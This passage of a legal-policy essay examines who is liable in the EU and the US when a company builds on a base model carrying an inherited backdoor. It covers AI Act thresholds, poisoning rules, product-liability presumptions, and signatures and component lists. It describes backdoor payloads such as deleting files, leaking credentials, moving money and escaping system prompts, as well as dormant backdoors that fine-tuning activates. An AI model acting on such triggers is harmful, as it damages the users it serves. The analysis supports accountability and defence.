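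Cursor is one of the exceptional cases, if its public figures use the same measure of compute as the Commission. It said that about a quarter of the compute behind Composer 2 came from the base model, so its own training would have used three times as much compute as the original, or nine times the threshold. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's summary of the guidelines, describes the threshold as an "indicative criterion", so a regulator could look at other evidence of how much the model changed. According to Freshfields, another law firm, a company that can't find out or estimate the original compute uses a threshold of one-third of 10²³ operations instead, or one-third of 10²⁵ for a model with systemic risk.

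Crossing the threshold does little to protect anyone from an inherited backdoor, because the new provider normally has to document only its own modification. Cursor, for example, would not have to describe the data that Moonshot used. The rule is stricter for models with systemic risk, since a company that modifies one beyond the threshold takes on all the systemic-risk duties, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*. Those duties include testing the whole model, including the inherited weights.

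The laboratory can also shift its duties by explicitly excluding the EU market. Otherwise it remains responsible for the model, as PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* explains. If a company ignores the exclusion and builds the model into a product for European customers, the EU guidelines treat that company as the model's provider.

### The article on poisoned models

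Article 15 of the Act comes closest to addressing inherited backdoors directly. It requires certain AI systems to have, where appropriate, measures to prevent, detect and respond to attacks on training data ("data poisoning") and on pre-trained components ("model poisoning"). A base model with a planted backdoor fits the description of model poisoning well, but the article mainly covers "unauthorised third parties". A laboratory lawfully controls its own weights before release, so a court would have to decide whether it counts as an unauthorised third party when its backdoor later compromises somebody else's service.

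Article 15 applies only to high-risk systems, such as software that ranks job applicants or controls the safety of a medical device. A household assistant that sorts email is unlikely to qualify. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act in July, postponed the high-risk rules until 2 December 2027 for systems in listed areas such as recruitment, and until 2 August 2028 for those that are part of regulated products such as medical devices. Article 15 would therefore not have applied even to a high-risk system at the time of the accident in March 2027.

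Once the rules apply, the supplier of a component for a high-risk system must agree in writing with the system's provider on what information and help it will give. Free and open-source components are exempt, except for general-purpose models. It is hard to see how this will work when the provider downloads a file from a public site and the only agreement is the licence.

### What the customer can claim

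The customer's best claim is under the European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024), which makes manufacturers pay for certain kinds of damage even if they were not at fault. It takes effect through national laws and covers products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. The Council of the European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* changed this date from 9 December. Older products stay under the previous rules unless they are later substantially modified (Product Law Perspective, 2026), so an assistant launched in summer 2026 could come under the new rules after a big enough update.

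Under the directive, software is a product whether the customer installs it or uses it over the internet. The Irish company is the assistant's manufacturer and is liable for defects in the components it chose to build in, including the model. It remains liable even if it shows that it trained the model carefully or that the laboratory planted the backdoor.

She may also be able to sue the laboratory as the manufacturer of a defective component. That depends on whether it released the model commercially, because the directive excludes free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. If the exclusion applies, the company is still liable for the defective model, but the laboratory is not. Publishing software on an open repository isn't commercial in itself, but it is commercial to supply it in exchange for money, or for personal data used for more than improving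 the software. The directive doesn't clearly settle whether a laboratory acts commercially when it gives away weights to attract customers to its paid service. Since free supply can still be commercial, she could reasonably argue that it does.

Whether a victim can get compensation depends as much on the kind of damage as on the choice of defendant. Under the directive, only natural persons can claim, and only for death, injury, property damage or the loss of private data. Many of the payloads in the experiments would cause other kinds of harm.

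| What the backdoor does | Claim under the directive? |
|---|---|
| Deletes a customer's private photographs | Yes, if she can't restore them at no cost |
| Makes a car misread a stop sign and injures someone | Yes |
| Uploads a programmer's credentials | Not for the leak by itself |
| Transfers money to the attacker | Probably not, if the loss is purely financial |
| Deletes a firm's business records | No |
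| Lets a user escape the service's system prompt | No, if only the service's owner loses |

A victim not covered by the directive would have to rely on contract, data-protection law or ordinary national liability law. The directive does not affect those claims, but they may require proof of fault, which is much harder to establish when the fault lies in training that the victim never saw.

### Proving the defect without finding the trigger

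The customer has to prove that the assistant was defective, that she suffered damage and that the defect caused it. This would be nearly impossible if she had to find the backdoor among billions of weights, but the directive makes proof easier. A court presumes a defect if the damage came from an obvious malfunction in ordinary use, and an assistant that deletes photographs when asked to sort email would probably qualify. It also presumes one if the company refuses to hand over relevant evidence, such as its logs. If the technical difficulties are still excessive, she needs to show only that a defect is likely. She does not have to explain how the AI system works. The company may rebut any of these presumptions.

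A less obvious payload would leave her in a weaker position. An insecure line of code or a slightly wrong answer looks like an ordinary language model mistake, so a court might not even recognise it as a malfunction.

The company's most promising defence is that nobody could have discovered the defect. The test is the most advanced knowledge available at the time, not what the company knew, so a company that never ran a scanner would still have to prove that even the best available method would have missed this backdoor. A company that runs the assistant as an online service keeps control of it after the sale, so a court would probably take account of scanners published later. Member states may remove this defence for particular kinds of product.

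Two other defences fit inherited backdoors badly:

- A manufacturer isn't liable if the defect probably arose after it released the product. The maker of a dormant backdoor like Gloaguen and colleagues' FAB could argue that its model was harmless until the company fine-tuned it. The natural reply is that a model built to turn malicious during ordinary training was already defective.
- Someone who substantially modifies another firm's product is not liable for damage related to a part that the modification did not affect. A firm that adds an adapter and leaves the original weights alone might try this argument. It would not help the Irish company, which is liable as the manufacturer of its own assistant, whether or not its fine-tuning counts as a substantial modification.

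The attacker's email does not reduce the company's liability either, because liability under the directive is not reduced when a third party exploits a defect. The customer's own fault can reduce it, so a user who bought a SHIP trigger, typed it in and then lost files would have a weak claim.

If the company and the laboratory are both liable, the customer can collect the whole sum from either. If the company pays, it could try to recover the money from the laboratory under national law. A disclaimer in the model's licence can't limit the customer's rights, but it may affect the company's claim against the laboratory. The company may also have waived that claim in advance, which the directive expressly allows when the supplier is a small software firm.

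### Voluntary guidance and contracts in the United States

The United States has no comprehensive federal law like the AI Act, and product liability is mostly a matter for the states. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), published by the standards agency NIST, is the nearest thing to a national reference on backdoors. It classifies attacks by the attacker's goals, access and knowledge, and lists possible defences for each type, with their limitations. According to the OECD, its coverage of generative AI includes supply-chain attacks and the security of agents. NIST describes the guidance as voluntary, so a company breaks no law by ignoring it, but a court could still treat it as evidence of what a careful company would have known.

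Government buyers can make security terms a condition of sale. In April 2025 the White House budget office told federal agencies, in memorandum M-25-22, to address matters such as data use and continued testing in their AI contracts. Private buyers can negotiate similar terms. A company adopting a model could ask the supplier to promise that the weights contain no backdoor, to help investigate incidents and to pay for resulting losses.

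A supplier that was itself deceived can truthfully promise that it knows of no backdoor. A promise to pay whether or not it knew protects the buyer much better, but only if the supplier has the money. Free models usually come "as is", under a licence that disclaims all warranties, and their users often have nobody to bargain with for better terms.

### Signatures and component lists

A claimant has to show where the faulty file came from. The laboratory's digital signature can establish this, because the check fails if anyone has changed even one weight. But a valid signature, like a matching hash, shows only the file's origin and integrity, not how the model will behave.

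The signature has to cover the whole package, because an intermediary can still alter the chat template if the laboratory signs only the weights. Each intermediary also needs to sign its own version and identify the original, since the laboratory's signature won't match a quantised copy. If the intermediary publishes its method and the method gives the same result each time, others can repeat the conversion and compare hashes. Repeating the original training is rarely practical, because it would cost too much and the laboratory may not share its data.

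A component list records what went into a product. For the household assistant, it would include the base model and its exact version, the source of the quantised copy, any adapter, the template and the software that runs the model. Composer 2's first users would have learned about Kimi from a published list. From December 2027, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, a law on the security of connected products, will require many manufacturers to keep a list of their software components, though they generally won't have to publish it. A list is most useful after somebody finds a backdoor, because every company with an accurate list can quickly check whether it has the same model. It can't reveal an unknown backdoor, and a dishonest supplier can leave things out.

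These records could decide the Irish company's claim against the laboratory. An expert could run a signed copy of the original weights with the trigger and show that the payload was there at release. A dormant backdoor would do nothing in this test, so the expert would have to fine-tune fresh copies on clean data chosen by someone else and show that the payload appears in those too.

### Should the laboratory or the company carry the duty?

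The case for putting the duty on the laboratory is that only the laboratory can search the pre-training data, review who had access to the weights and compare earlier versions of the model. If a thousand companies build on the same model, one thorough search by the laboratory could replace a weaker search by each of them. A small company has little chance of finding a backdoor that a specialist's scanner missed, so making small companies liable may not prevent many accidents. The directive recognises that manufacturers have better information than their customers, and the same imbalance exists between a laboratory and a company that downloads its model.

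This argument holds only if the laboratory is honest. A laboratory that planted the backdoor already knows about it, and a duty to inspect will not make it disclose the fact. It may also be abroad, bankrupt or anonymous. Heavy liability for free releases could discourage honest laboratories from publishing weights, which would leave outside researchers with fewer models to examine. The EU gives a similar reason for its exclusion, which is meant to avoid hampering innovation and research.

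The company that sells the service is easier to find and has taken the customer's money. It chose the model and decides whether the assistant may delete files without asking. In this example, a recycle bin that keeps deleted files for 30 days would have saved the photographs even if nobody knew about the backdoor. The company also holds the logs and can shut the service down. Liability gives it a reason to take precautions that the laboratory can't take, because the laboratory doesn't know what tools the company will connect to the model.

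The objection is that the company may have to compensate everyone harmed by sabotage it couldn't detect. A large firm can spread that cost over its customers, but one serious incident could bankrupt a small firm and leave the victims unpaid.

The directive's approach to compensation seems right, because the customer shouldn't have to work out which of two businesses caused a fault inside the model. It works less well between the businesses themselves, because a laboratory that profits indirectly from free weights may owe the company using them neither information about the training data nor a share of the damages. A modest remedy would be to require large laboratories to keep their training records and search them when a company reports a suspicious output, even if the model is free. This would cost an honest laboratory fairly little, and if a dishonest one refused, a court could treat the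 refusal as some evidence against it.
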